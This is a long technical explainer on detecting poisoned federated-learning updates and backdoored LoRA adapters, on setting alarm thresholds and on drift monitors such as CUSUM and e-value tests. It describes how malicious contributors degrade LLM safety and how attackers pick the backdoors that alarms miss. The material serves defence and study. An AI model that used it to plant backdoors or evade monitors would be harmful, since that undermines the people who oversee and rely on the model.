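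Suppose the ten norms are 0.90, 0.95, 0.98, 1.00, 1.00, 1.02, 1.05, 1.10, 1.10 and 2.40. Their median is 1.01, and the median distance from it is 0.05. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826 gives a scaled median absolute deviation of about 0.074, which is comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. Each update's score is its distance from 1.01 divided by this scaled deviation, and the server flags any score above 3.

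The update of 2.40 scores 18.8, but it comes from an honest firm that trades in medicines. The firm marks emails about pills as legitimate, so its copy of the filter has to change a lot. One of the two updates of 1.10 comes from a firm that is planting a backdoor, but it scores only 1.2. The alarm therefore flags the honest firm and misses the attacker. Any threshold low enough to catch the backdoor would also flag the medicine firm and the harmless update of 0.90, which scores 1.5.

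If the alarm used the mean and standard deviation instead, it would not flag the largest update. The mean is 1.15 and the standard deviation 0.44, so that update would score only 2.8, below the threshold of 3. No update could trigger the alarm, however large, because none of ten values can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from their mean.

### Comparing contributors with each other

Krum, the method that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, looks at whole updates instead of their sizes. If there are n contributors and the server expects at most f malicious ones, each update gets the score

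sᵢ = Σ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖², over the n − f − 2 updates closest to gᵢ

With ten firms and f = 2, an update's score is the sum of its squared distances to the six nearest updates. Krum applies the update with the lowest score and discards the other nine. The medicine firm's update is far from all the others, so Krum would never choose it and the filter would never learn from that firm's mail. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates, so it discards fewer. Both methods compare every pair of updates, which takes 45 comparisons for ten firms but about 12.5 million for 5,000 phones.

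The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately and takes the median of the values that the contributors sent. The trimmed mean sorts the values, removes a share β from each end and averages the rest. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives the formula for parameter k, with m contributors, as

uₖ = (1/((1 − 2β)m)) × Σ of the remaining values

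If five firms send 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 9.0 for a parameter, the mean is 1.96. The median is 0.2, and the trimmed mean with one value removed from each end is 0.23. If the parameter concerns the word "pills", a medicine firm might send 0.8 while the other four send 0. The median and trimmed mean are then both 0, so these methods discard the medicine firm's value just as they discarded the 9.0, without alerting anyone.

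These methods have mathematical guarantees, but the guarantees are limited. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) showed that the trimmed mean can achieve an error on the order of α/√n + 1/√(nm), where α is the malicious share, m is the number of contributors and n here is the number of examples each one holds. Adding contributors shrinks only the second term, and the first term, which is the error due to the attackers, falls only if each contributor has more data. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) adds that, under weaker assumptions about the updates, the error of both methods grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model with 100 times as many parameters could have ten times the error.

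### Comparing updates with trusted data or past behaviour

All the methods so far treat the majority as the standard. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server a standard of its own. The server collects a small clean dataset, often about 100 examples, and trains on it in every round to produce its own update g₀. It then gives each contributor a trust score:

TSᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

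The cosine is 1 if the two updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The server rescales every update to the norm of g₀, then averages the results using the trust scores as weights. An update that points away from g₀ gets a weight of zero.

In the example, the server's trusted mail might contain nothing about pills. The medicine firm's cosine could then be 0.2, while ordinary firms have 0.8. The firm planting the backdoor also trains on its ordinary mail, so its cosine could be 0.7. FLTrust would give the attacker nearly as much weight as an ordinary firm, and the medicine firm a quarter as much. Adding some of the medicine firm's mail to the trusted set should help, though the firm would have to agree to share it.

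*FLDetector* (2022) compares each contributor with its own past. An honest contributor's update should change from round to round roughly as the shared model's movement would lead one to expect. The predicted update is

ĝᵢ(t) = gᵢ(t−1) + H(w(t) − w(t−1))

where w(t) is the shared model in round t and H is an estimate of how gradients change as the model moves. The distance between the predicted and actual updates, averaged over several rounds, is the contributor's suspicion score. If the scores fall into more than one group, FLDetector flags the group with the higher scores.

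This should suit the medicine firm, whose updates are predictable because they are large in every round. A firm that has just started selling medicines might still trigger the alarm. Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues also use history in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*. Their filter treats the models that contributors send as a time series and looks for anomalies. They designed it for cases where malicious contributors far outnumber honest ones, so any comparison with the majority would favour the attackers.

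### Alarms and damage limits

Only some of these methods tell the operator whom to investigate:

| Method | Standard of comparison | Effect | Names a suspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm limit | A fixed length | Shrinks long updates | No |
| Norm score | Other contributors' norms | Flags unusual norms | Yes |
| Krum | The nearest other updates | Applies one update | No |
| Median, trimmed mean | Other values of the same parameter | Ignores extreme values | No |
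| FLTrust | An update from trusted data | Changes the weights | Only through weights of zero |
| FLDetector | The contributor's own past | Flags inconsistent contributors | Yes |

A damage limit can be useful even if it often shrinks honest firms' updates, because halving an honest update for one round does little harm. A false alarm does more harm if the operator reacts by expelling the firm. The server can get some of the benefit of both limits and alarms by applying a limit automatically and recording how often each contributor exceeds it. The operator should call a firm that exceeds the limit in 40 rounds out of 50, whatever the reason.

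### How often the checks exclude honest contributors

The published results depend heavily on how much the data differ between contributors. In the best-known result for FLTrust, a model for handwritten digits had an error rate of 4% even though 60% of the contributors were malicious and used an attack designed for FLTrust. In that experiment, every contributor had the same mixture of digits. Cao and colleagues say that the method needs trusted data reasonably close to the contributors' overall data.

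*FLDetector* states that earlier defences can resist only a few malicious contributors in practice, and proposes a method for handling larger numbers. But *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector couldn't identify malicious contributors accurately in many cases, and attributed this to differences between honest contributors' data.

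Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, retested several methods on five image datasets with 100 to 400 contributors. For four of the datasets they made the data uneven by sending half of the examples of each class to one group of contributors and spreading the rest over the others. The most useful test had no attackers at all, so that every flag was a false alarm:

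| Method | Honest contributors flagged, without any attack |
|---|---|
| FLDetector | 32–48% |
| FLTrust | 11–25% |
| DeepSight | 0–8% |
| SafeFL-CL (the paper's own method) | 0–2% |

SafeFL-CL builds artificial examples from the sequence of early shared models, measures each contributor's loss on them and keeps the largest group of contributors with similar losses. Its low false alarm rate is encouraging, but the paper contains two contradictions. In one case where 30% of contributors were malicious, it reports that FLDetector flagged every honest contributor and missed no attackers. That would make FLDetector's accuracy 30%, but the table gives 70%. The figures agree if the columns for false alarms and misses were swapped, which would mean that FLDetector flagged nobody. The paper also describes a second method that flags about half the contributors in every round, yet reports an accuracy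 above 90% for it when all of them were honest. The results need to be reproduced independently before anyone relies on the paper's ranking of the methods.

The same case shows why accuracy is a poor measure here. When 30% of contributors are malicious, a check that never flags anyone is 70% accurate. FLTrust's accuracy under five of the attacks ranged from 71% to 92%, so at worst it was barely more accurate than flagging no one. Real systems may have a far lower proportion of attackers, which would make a check that flags no one look even more accurate.

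Excluding honest contributors also damages the model. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared methods on small photographs divided unevenly among 1,000 contributors. Plain averaging, the norm limit and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6% accuracy. Multi-Krum reached 86.2% and the median 84.2%, but Krum, which uses a single contributor's update per round, reached only 46.9%.

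*Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) warns that overall accuracy can hide harm to one contributor. If the ten firms receive equal amounts of mail and the medicine firm's accuracy falls from 95% to 75%, the average falls by only 2 points. Each firm should therefore report to the server how accurate the shared filter is on its own mail. A sharp fall at one firm after the server starts ignoring its updates suggests that the server was wrong to exclude it.

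### Federated fine-tuning of language models

Contributors who fine-tune a language model together usually exchange LoRA adapters, because full updates would be too large. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when some contributors train on harmful requests and answers. The experiments used Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured how safely the finished model responded to harmful requests. The honest contributors' data came from collections of real chatbot conversations.

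With 20% of contributors malicious, one safety score for the Llama model fell from 75.8 to 20.8 out of 100. At 30%, the standard defences made little difference:

| Method, with 30% malicious contributors | Honest data from LMSYS-Chat | Honest data from WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 14.8 | 7.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 20.6 | 4.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 11.4 | 6.0 |
| Probe on each contributor's final update | 66.0 | 54.8 |
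| Probe on a separate checking adapter | 77.1 | 51.4 |
| *Plain average, no malicious contributors* | *75.8* | *53.9* |

Tao and colleagues argue that Multi-Krum and similar methods assume that honest updates lie close together, which isn't true of LoRA updates. Their probe is a logistic regression, like the weight classifiers described earlier. It uses the changes in the B matrices of the model's first layer to estimate the probability that an update is malicious. The server then gives less weight to contributors whose updates are probably malicious.

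The probe nearly restored the original safety scores, but it must be trained on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates before the joint training starts. Its success against one kind of harmful training doesn't guarantee that it would detect another. The safety scores also don't show how many honest contributors lost influence. A third version of the probe, which checks every local training step, restored safety on the WildChat data but lowered a separate score for answer quality from 3.95 to 3.02. The other two versions left that score about the same or slightly better, so restoring safety does not always reduce answer quality.

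The probe also became less reliable as training progressed, because everyone's updates gradually changed. For two of the versions, Tao and colleagues responded by fixing each contributor's weight after the early rounds, so a contributor that turned malicious later would keep the weight it had earned. The version with a checking adapter avoids this by having contributors train a second adapter from a fixed starting point, solely for inspection. But this relies on contributors honestly training it on the same data as the real one.

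*FedLNS* (2026) reduces the data to compare by examining only the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the model and hold a small share of its parameters. The reasoning is that, among millions or billions of parameters, ordinary differences between honest contributors can hide an attack. The server compares each contributor's changes to these layers with a reference built from the latest changes of contributors it has seen before. The medicine firm's problem remains, because a reference built from other firms' past updates may not resemble its own updates.

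### How many attackers are realistic?

Tao and colleagues ran tests in which 20% to 50% of contributors were malicious, and Dou and colleagues used 30%. Shejwalkar and colleagues had argued years earlier that such shares were absurd for systems with many phones. Gboard, for example, had about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to reach 25%. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic maximum at 0.1% for attackers who only corrupt the data on a phone, and 0.01% for those who break into the software and alter its updates.

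Their argument rests largely on cost. Controlling 0.01% of a billion phones means controlling 100,000, which would cost $2.5 million at their price of $25 each, before paying engineers to maintain the malicious software. Anyone with that much control over people's phones could make money more easily by stealing passwords. They also assume that the service can keep out fake contributors, whereas Cao and colleagues and Dou and colleagues explicitly allow for attackers who create them.

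Random selection further weakens attackers who control only a small share of phones. If the server picks 50 phones per round and 0.01% of all phones are malicious, only about one round in 200 includes a malicious phone. If 10% are malicious, nearly every round includes at least one.

In the experiments by Shejwalkar and colleagues, attacks at these low rates did limited damage to most models, even with plain averaging. On the small photographs, manipulated updates from 0.01% of contributors reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9%. But on a dataset of shopping records, the same share reduced it from 85.4% to 76.4%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that plain averaging is highly robust. For handwritten characters, the paper reports a loss of 10 points in its introduction but about 2 in its results section. The evidence for simple defences is stronger. With a limit on the norm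 of each update, the loss stayed below 1 point on all three datasets, even when 1% of contributors were malicious. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious contributors, the loss was still under 5 points.

The ranges came from surveys and discussions with experts, not from a count of compromised phones. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, so they probably knew more than most about how such systems work, but their employer had an interest in the conclusion. The study covers only attacks that reduce the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor can succeed without reducing it, so these results don't show that a norm limit would stop one.

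*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) agrees that many studies assume attackers control an implausibly large share of contributors, and adds that studies shouldn't assume attackers can see honest contributors' updates. But it considers shares of 1% to 10% practical, which is at least 10 times the earlier maximum for corrupted data and at least 100 times the one for manipulated updates.

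Other critics say the tests are too easy on the defences. *Decoding FL Defenses* found that about 40% of the studies it examined used only simple attacks, such as random noise or swapped labels. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers usually test each defence in isolation, against few attacks and with inconsistent settings. They built a common benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences to make the results comparable. A study can also simulate far too many attackers while using only crude attacks, and its detection rate is then weak evidence of how the defence would perform in a real system.

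The dispute over phones matters less for the ten firms, because a single dishonest firm is already 10% of the contributors. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider manipulated updates unlikely in such small groups, since contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. But a contract doesn't stop outsiders from emailing poisoned messages to one of the firms. The researchers found corrupted data completely ineffective in small groups, even with plain averaging, but again they tested only attacks on general accuracy. The ten firms would have to test for themselves whether a backdoor planted through one firm's incoming mail still works after averaging.

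## Setting thresholds: false alarms against missed attacks

Suppose the site where the firm found its adapter is screening 10,000 adapters, 10 of which are poisoned. Its alarm catches 95% of poisoned adapters and falsely flags 1% of clean ones. On average it flags 9.5 of the 10 poisoned adapters and 99.9 of the 9,990 clean ones, about 109 in total. Only 8.7% of the flagged adapters are poisoned, so an engineer who investigates one will usually find nothing wrong.

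Bayes' rule explains why:

odds after an alarm = odds before it × (catch rate / false alarm rate)

The alarm multiplies the odds by 95, but they start at 10 to 9,990. Afterwards they are still only about 1 to 10.5.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains why a detector for rare computer break-ins needs a very low false alarm rate. Its example is a small network that logs a million records a day and suffers two attempted break-ins, each affecting about 10 records. If a detector caught every attack and had a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 67% would be real, and cutting the catch rate to 70% would lower that share only to 58%.

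Axelsson's traffic and attack figures were assumptions, but his argument holds as long as attacks are rare. Nobody knows what share of public adapters are poisoned. If 100 in 10,000 were poisoned instead of 10, the same alarm would flag 95 poisoned adapters and 99 clean ones, so about half of investigations would find a poisoned adapter.

### Choosing a threshold from costs and capacity

The table shows four possible thresholds for the site's alarm, from strictest to loosest, with invented but plausible error rates. The last column compares each threshold with the stricter one above it.

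| False alarm rate | Catch rate | Clean adapters flagged | Poisoned adapters flagged | Extra investigations per extra poisoned adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 50% | 1 | 5 | |
| 0.1% | 80% | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 1% | 95% | 100 | 9.5 | 61 |
| 5% | 99% | 500 | 9.9 | 1,000 |

If an investigation costs $200, moving from a 0.1% to a 1% false alarm rate costs about $12,200 for each additional poisoned adapter found. Moving from 1% to 5% costs $200,000 for each one. The site should choose 1% if a missed adapter does $20,000 of damage on average, and 0.1% if it does $5,000. A site that can't estimate the damage can at least decide whether finding one more poisoned adapter is worth 1,000 investigations. Fixed conventions, such as the usual PSI cut-offs, don't depend on these costs or on how rare real problems are.

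Staff time may determine the threshold before other considerations do. Cobb and Van Looveren (2023), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, point out that every detection requires a manual response, so operators need to be able to specify how often they will accept a false one. If an investigation takes two hours, 109 investigations would keep one person busy for more than five weeks. A site with 40 hours to spare can investigate 20 adapters, so it should choose the 0.1% threshold, which flags 18.

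A site could also investigate the adapters with the 20 highest scores, whatever those scores are. But if an attacker uploaded 50 poisoned adapters at once, the staff would still examine only 20. A site that does this should also count how many adapters exceed a fixed threshold, so that it notices a sudden increase.

### Alert fatigue

These calculations assume that people investigate every alarm, but they may stop if most are false. Axelsson suspected that they would stop even when there were few enough alarms to investigate them all. He found no experiments on this in intrusion detection and relied on studies of power stations, paper mills, steel mills and large ships. Those studies suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its alerts are false, and 91% of the adapter alarm's alerts are false.

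This evidence is indirect and old. Staff who screen adapters may tolerate more false alarms than a power station's crew, because they can take their time checking an alert. But attackers can exploit alarm fatigue. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that an intruder should try to get past an electronic alarm during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms and respond less carefully.

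*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, and it proposes policies that specify how long to wait before responding. The firm could do something similar with its spam filter by automatically holding back a suspicious batch of training mail for two days, then releasing it if nothing else looks wrong. A false alarm would only delay the batch briefly, so this alarm can have a much lower threshold than one that wakes an engineer at night.

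The firm should also record whether anyone investigated each alarm, how long the investigation took and what they found. If staff have started closing alerts within a minute, the real miss rate is higher than the one measured in tests.

### Small calibration sets

To choose a threshold, the site needs to know its false alarm rate, which it can estimate from clean adapters. Suppose an alarm flags none of n clean adapters. If its true false alarm rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

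p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean adapters, none flagged | False alarm rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 adapters, the limit is close to 3/n. With only four clean adapters for a given model, as in the Qwen experiments described earlier, an alarm with a perfect score could still flag half of all clean adapters, or about 5,000 false alarms on the site.

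The same limits apply if the site sets its threshold at the highest value among its clean adapters. This choice guarantees no false alarms among those adapters, so their absence is not evidence of a low false alarm rate. On average, a threshold set this way from n clean adapters flags one in n + 1 new clean adapters, which is 20% when n is four and about 2% when n is 50.

The site could instead fit a bell curve to 50 clean values and set the threshold at the point that only 0.1% of clean values should exceed. The threshold would look precise, but 50 values provide almost no evidence about how common such extreme values are. If they are more common than the bell curve predicts, the real false alarm rate may be many times higher than 0.1%.

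Catch rates are uncertain for the same reason. If an alarm detects all 30 poisoned adapters in a test, its miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%. Both calculations assume that the test adapters are an independent, random sample of those the site will receive.

### Many tests, repeated every day

Suppose the firm runs 100 tests on its mail every day, each with a false alarm rate of 1%. On a day when nothing is wrong, the tests raise one false alarm on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm that day is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

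The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With a rate of 0.01% per test, the chance of any false alarm in a day is at most 1%, whether or not the tests are independent. But each test becomes less sensitive. For a normally distributed statistic, the threshold for flagging an increase rises from 2.33 to 3.72 standard deviations, so a change has to be 60% larger to have an even chance of detection.

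The correction is stricter than necessary when tests overlap, as tests on email length, word count and file size would. The firm can allow for this by replaying old, uneventful days and recording the most extreme of the 100 results on each. Setting the threshold at the level this result exceeds on 1% of days gives the intended false alarm rate. The firm needs several hundred such days for a reasonable estimate of that level. Dropping tests that nobody would act on also helps, and is easier.

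Repeating one test causes the same problem. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, notes that checking a stable model daily at the 5% level will almost certainly produce false alarms within a year. If the checks are independent, we should expect about 18.

Adding each day's data to the previous data and testing again can raise the false alarm rate above the one chosen for the test. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* simulated a textbook test with a 10% false alarm rate. The rate was correct when the test was run once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When it was run repeatedly as the sample grew to 1,000, the share of simulations with a false alarm soon exceeded 10%.

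A Bonferroni correction can cover an endless series of looks at the data if the false-alarm rates allowed at each look add up to a finite total. The paper's better version gives look i a fraction 6/(π²i²) of that total. If the total is 5%, the tenth look gets 0.03% and the hundredth gets 0.0003%. This controls false alarms but makes the test needlessly weak, because it doesn't account for how much data successive looks share.

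### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a standard method from factory quality control. It accepts that false alarms will happen and controls the average time between them. Each day the firm converts its statistic to z, the distance from the reference mean in standard deviations. It then updates two totals, which both start at 0:

S⁺ₜ = max(0, S⁺ₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

S⁻ₜ = max(0, S⁻ₜ₋₁ − zₜ − k)

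The first total detects increases and the second detects decreases. An alarm fires when either exceeds the limit h. Subtracting the allowance k each day stops ordinary variation from building up. In the university lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) recommends an allowance of half the shift that the operator most wants to detect, so 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation.

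Suppose the spam filter normally blocks 50% of mail, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Over five days it blocks 51%, 54%, 52%, 50% and 53%. The z values are 0.5, 2, 1, 0 and 1.5, and with an allowance of 0.5, the upper totals are 0, 1.5, 2, 1.5 and 2.5. No single day looks alarming, but if the average stays at 52%, the total will rise by about 0.5 a day and pass a limit of 5 after about ten days in all.

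The average number of steps before an alarm is the average run length, or ARL. JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance of a control chart*, from a maker of statistics software, gives the values for a limit of 5. A formula known as Siegmund's approximation gives the values for a limit of 4. For the upper total, it is

ARL ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), where Δ = shift − k and b = h + 1.166

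For the lower total, Δ is −shift − k. Adding 1/ARL for the two totals gives 1/ARL for the complete alarm. With an allowance of 0.5:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Average steps to an alarm, limit 4 | Average steps to an alarm, limit 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every alarm is false) | 169 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 74 | 139 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 10.4 |

Raising the limit from 4 to 5 nearly triples the time between false alarms. It delays detection by only about two days for a shift of one standard deviation, but by 65 days for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation. An operator who wants to catch small, slow changes should therefore reduce the allowance as well as choose the limit.

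A simple alarm that fires whenever one day's value is more than three standard deviations from the mean gives a false alarm every 370 days on average. It takes about 44 days to detect a shift of one standard deviation, four times as long as CUSUM with a limit of 5. It usually detects a shift of four standard deviations on the first day, one day sooner than CUSUM.

The times in the table are averages, and individual runs vary widely. A simulation in SigmaXL, another statistics package, shows that the median time to a false alarm is shorter than the average. Even with an average of 465 days, the chance of a false alarm in the first 100 days is roughly 19%.

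The table also assumes that days are independent and that the firm knows the true mean and standard deviation. If the firm estimates the mean from 16 days, the estimate is typically off by a quarter of a standard deviation. CUSUM cannot distinguish this error from a real shift of the same size, so false alarms come every 139 days on average instead of every 465. A longer reference period reduces the error, provided nothing changed during it.

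SAS's software documentation lists three ways to design a CUSUM: from run lengths, error probabilities or costs. Run lengths are probably easiest for the spam filter, because staff can more easily say whether they would accept one false alarm a year than estimate what a false alarm costs.

### Tests that remain valid at every look

CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm. *Anytime-valid* tests give a stronger guarantee, which *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines as a limit α on the probability that the monitor ever raises a false alarm.

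These tests work like a series of fair bets. Suppose the filter's normal error rate is 5% and the firm fears a rise to 10%. The firm starts with an imaginary dollar and bets all its money on each labelled email. If the filter makes an error, the money doubles (0.10/0.05). If the filter is correct, the money is multiplied by 0.947 (0.90/0.95). At an error rate of 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the firm neither gains nor loses on average.

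By Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 in such a game is at most 1 in 20. The firm can therefore check its balance after every email and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the filter's whole life. Each multiplier is an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing has changed.

If the error rate rises to 10%, the logarithm of the balance grows by 0.0207 per email on average, so reaching $20 takes about ln(20)/0.0207 = 145 emails. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses the same formula with a false alarm level of 1% and growth of 0.05 per observation, and gets about 92 observations. The paper warns that evidence will stall if the model changes in a way the operator did not anticipate. In the spam example, if the error rate rose to only 6%, the balance would shrink on average and the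 alarm would usually never fire. The firm can guard against this by splitting its dollar among bets on several error rates.

A long quiet period also delays detection, because the balance shrinks while the error rate is normal. In the spam example, after 10,000 quiet emails, a rise to 10% would take about 8,200 more emails to detect. Farran's method, PITMonitor, shortens this delay by starting a new bet at every step. The bet that starts at step τ receives 1/(τ(τ + 1)) of the original dollar, and these shares add up to one dollar. With the same bets as in the spam example, this would cut the delay to about 1,000 emails.

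The spam example assumes a known normal error rate. *Conformal martingales* avoid this by betting on ranks. If nothing has changed, the newest score is equally likely to take any rank among the scores so far, whatever their distribution. The monitor bets that some ranks will come up more often than others and learns from earlier results which ones to favour. Farran points out that scores from after a change gradually join the comparison group, so new scores start to look normal, and a monitor that doesn't detect the change fairly soon may never detect it.

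### Error rates and delays in practice

Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 artificial data streams for each of three types of change. Every stream had 2,500 observations before the change and 2,500 after it. The scores recorded where each outcome fell in the range that the model had predicted, so the monitor could detect a model that had become overconfident. Delays are in observations:

| Detector | Runs with a false alarm | Delay, sudden change | Delay, gradual change | Delay, change spreading from part of the data |
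|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 405 | 666 | 2,050 |
| EDDM | 91.3% | 344 | 562 | 1,759 |

PITMonitor detected the change in every run in which it had not already raised a false alarm. But ADWIN, which has no lifelong guarantee, was faster and raised fewer false alarms. ADWIN's false alarm rate of 0.9% applies only to these 2,500 observations, which the spam filter would receive in six hours at 10,000 emails a day. The comparison is unfair to DDM and EDDM, because they are designed for a stream of right and wrong answers. Farran had to create one by counting every prediction whose error exceeded the training median as wrong, so about half of all predictions were counted as wrong from the start.

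The guarantee also depends on assumptions that real data often violate. Conformal martingales require *exchangeability*, meaning that every order of the scores is equally likely if nothing has changed. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, used a conformal martingale to control a system that corrected forecasts of electricity use, weather and traffic. At the 5% level, at most about 7 of their 135 runs on uncorrupted data should have produced a false alarm. All 135 did, and some produced more than 1,000.

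Some of these alarms may have been correct, since Han and Qu didn't claim that the real data were free of drift, but two further experiments suggest that many were false. When the researchers gave the monitor independent artificial scores, it fired in at most 1 of 60 runs, so the program worked. When they ran the complete system on artificial data without drift, it fired in all 60 runs, always within the first 67 steps. Each forecast covered 96 steps and shared 95 of them with the next, so one surprise could affect many scores in a row. The system also kept adjusting itself, which changed the scores. The experiment doesn't show which of these effects mattered more.

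Each alarm then automatically made the system adapt more aggressively, and during one weather disturbance its error reached 12 times that of the same system without the alarm. Han and Qu recommend testing the monitor, set up exactly as it is deployed, on data that contains no change, and publishing the raw number of alarms. The spam filter's owner could replay several quiet months of mail through the monitor before letting an alarm trigger retraining.

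Even a correct alarm may concern a harmless change. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* avoids this by testing the model's errors. Its alarm fires when

lower limit on current error > upper limit on reference error + tolerance

The lower limit remains valid every time the firm checks it, even if the data keep drifting. Suppose the filter misclassified 5% of its reference mail, the margin of uncertainty is 2.5 points and the firm tolerates a rise of 5 points. The alarm can fire only once the firm is confident that the error rate exceeds 12.5%. In tests on handwritten digits with a tolerance of 10 points, the alarm consistently fired when the researchers moved the digits within the image, but not for several kinds of blur and scribble that looked worse to people.

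The paper also explains how to turn such a test into a continuous alarm like CUSUM by starting a new test at every step. If each test has a false alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps. With daily checks, δ should be about 0.27% for at most one false alarm a year on average.

This method needs labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* replaces them with a second model that predicts where the first will make large errors. The alarm tracks how many cases the second model flags as likely to have large errors. In tests on four tabular datasets, this approach detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were for harmless ones. An alternative that tracked the average predicted error detected 67% of harmful shifts, and 41% of its alarms were for harmless ones.

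Real changes were harder to detect. The researchers trained income classifiers on 2014 census data from individual US states and applied them to other states and later years. The alarm detected only 48% of harmful shifts, although 1.9% of its alarms were false. On average, it fired 427 observations after the change. The method assumes that the second model won't start to mistake many more easy cases for risky ones. A firm that gets labels for even a small random sample of mail should use them to check this assumption.

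Newer methods are designed to ignore changes that the operator expects. *WATCH* (2025) gives more weight to past cases that resemble current inputs, so that it raises an alarm for concept drift or extreme changes in the inputs but not for mild ones. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) applies a similar idea to credit scoring, with a test that takes each month's total number of defaults as given and examines which loans defaulted. A recession that multiplies every borrower's odds of default by the same factor should not set off the test, but a model that has started to exaggerate the differences between borrowers should.

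### Combining alarms

Suppose the adapter site has two alarms, each with a 95% catch rate and a 1% false alarm rate. It can investigate an adapter if either alarm fires, or only if both do. If the alarms make their mistakes independently, the results are:

| Rule | Clean adapters flagged | Poisoned adapters flagged | Share of flagged adapters that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm alone | 100 | 9.5 | 9% |
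| Either alarm | 199 | 10 | 5% |
| Both alarms | 1 | 9 | 90% |

Requiring both alarms to fire helps less with the base-rate problem than it would if their mistakes were independent, which they rarely are. For example, two weight statistics may both flag a clean adapter because its publisher trained it for unusually long. If the second alarm fires for 10% of the clean adapters that the first one flags, instead of 1%, the site gets ten false alarms rather than one. If the two alarms always fire together, requiring both is no better than using one.

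Alarms that use different kinds of evidence are more likely to catch attacks that the others miss. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, the weight statistic caught every poisoned adapter that the probe phrases missed on the smaller Qwen model, so investigating when either alarm fired would have found all the poisoned adapters. Investigating only when both fired would have missed the ones the probe phrases missed. On the larger model, it would have missed more than half of the poisoned adapters, because the weight statistics missed that many.

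Requiring both is still useful when one check takes much less compute than the other. The site could measure the weights of all 10,000 adapters and run probe phrases only on those with unusual values. The weight threshold should then be low, because the second check can remove false alarms but can't recover a poisoned adapter that the first one missed.

With many alarms, the firm can choose a rule between these extremes. If it runs 100 independent daily tests at 1% and responds only when at least three fire, the daily chance of a false alarm falls from 63% to 8%. But it will ignore a fault that affects only one or two tests, as a broken feed from a single office might. The firm should therefore let the most important tests raise an alarm alone, at a stricter threshold.

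E-values are easier to combine. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that the average of several e-values is itself an e-value, even if they depend on each other. Suppose the firm runs ten betting monitors on the same mail and raises an alarm when their average balance reaches $20. One monitor with $200 is enough, and so are five with $40 each, even if the others are at $0. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is still at most 5%, as long as each monitor's bets are fair. If newsletters or overlapping forecasts make the bets unfair, as in Han and Qu's experiment, averaging won't restore the guarantee.

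## What alarms miss when the attacker expects them

Suppose the adapter site tests its alarm on ten kinds of backdoor. The alarm always catches nine of them and never catches the tenth, so the site records an average catch rate of 90%. An attacker who knows how the alarm works will use the tenth kind, so the catch rate against that attacker is 0%. Such an attacker looks for whichever attack the alarm is worst at catching, and that may be one nobody has tested.

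Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how large this gap can be and described a program that tries to read a trigger from a model's weights without running the model. The program takes the weight difference ΔW between the suspect model and a trusted one. For every token in the vocabulary, it multiplies ΔW by x, the list of numbers that represents the token at a given layer. The length of ΔWx shows how much the layer's response to that token differs between the two models. Raw lengths are misleading because they are similar even in unrelated clean models (a correlation of 0.78). The program therefore standardises each token's length against clean models and picks the token with the highest score in any layer it reads.

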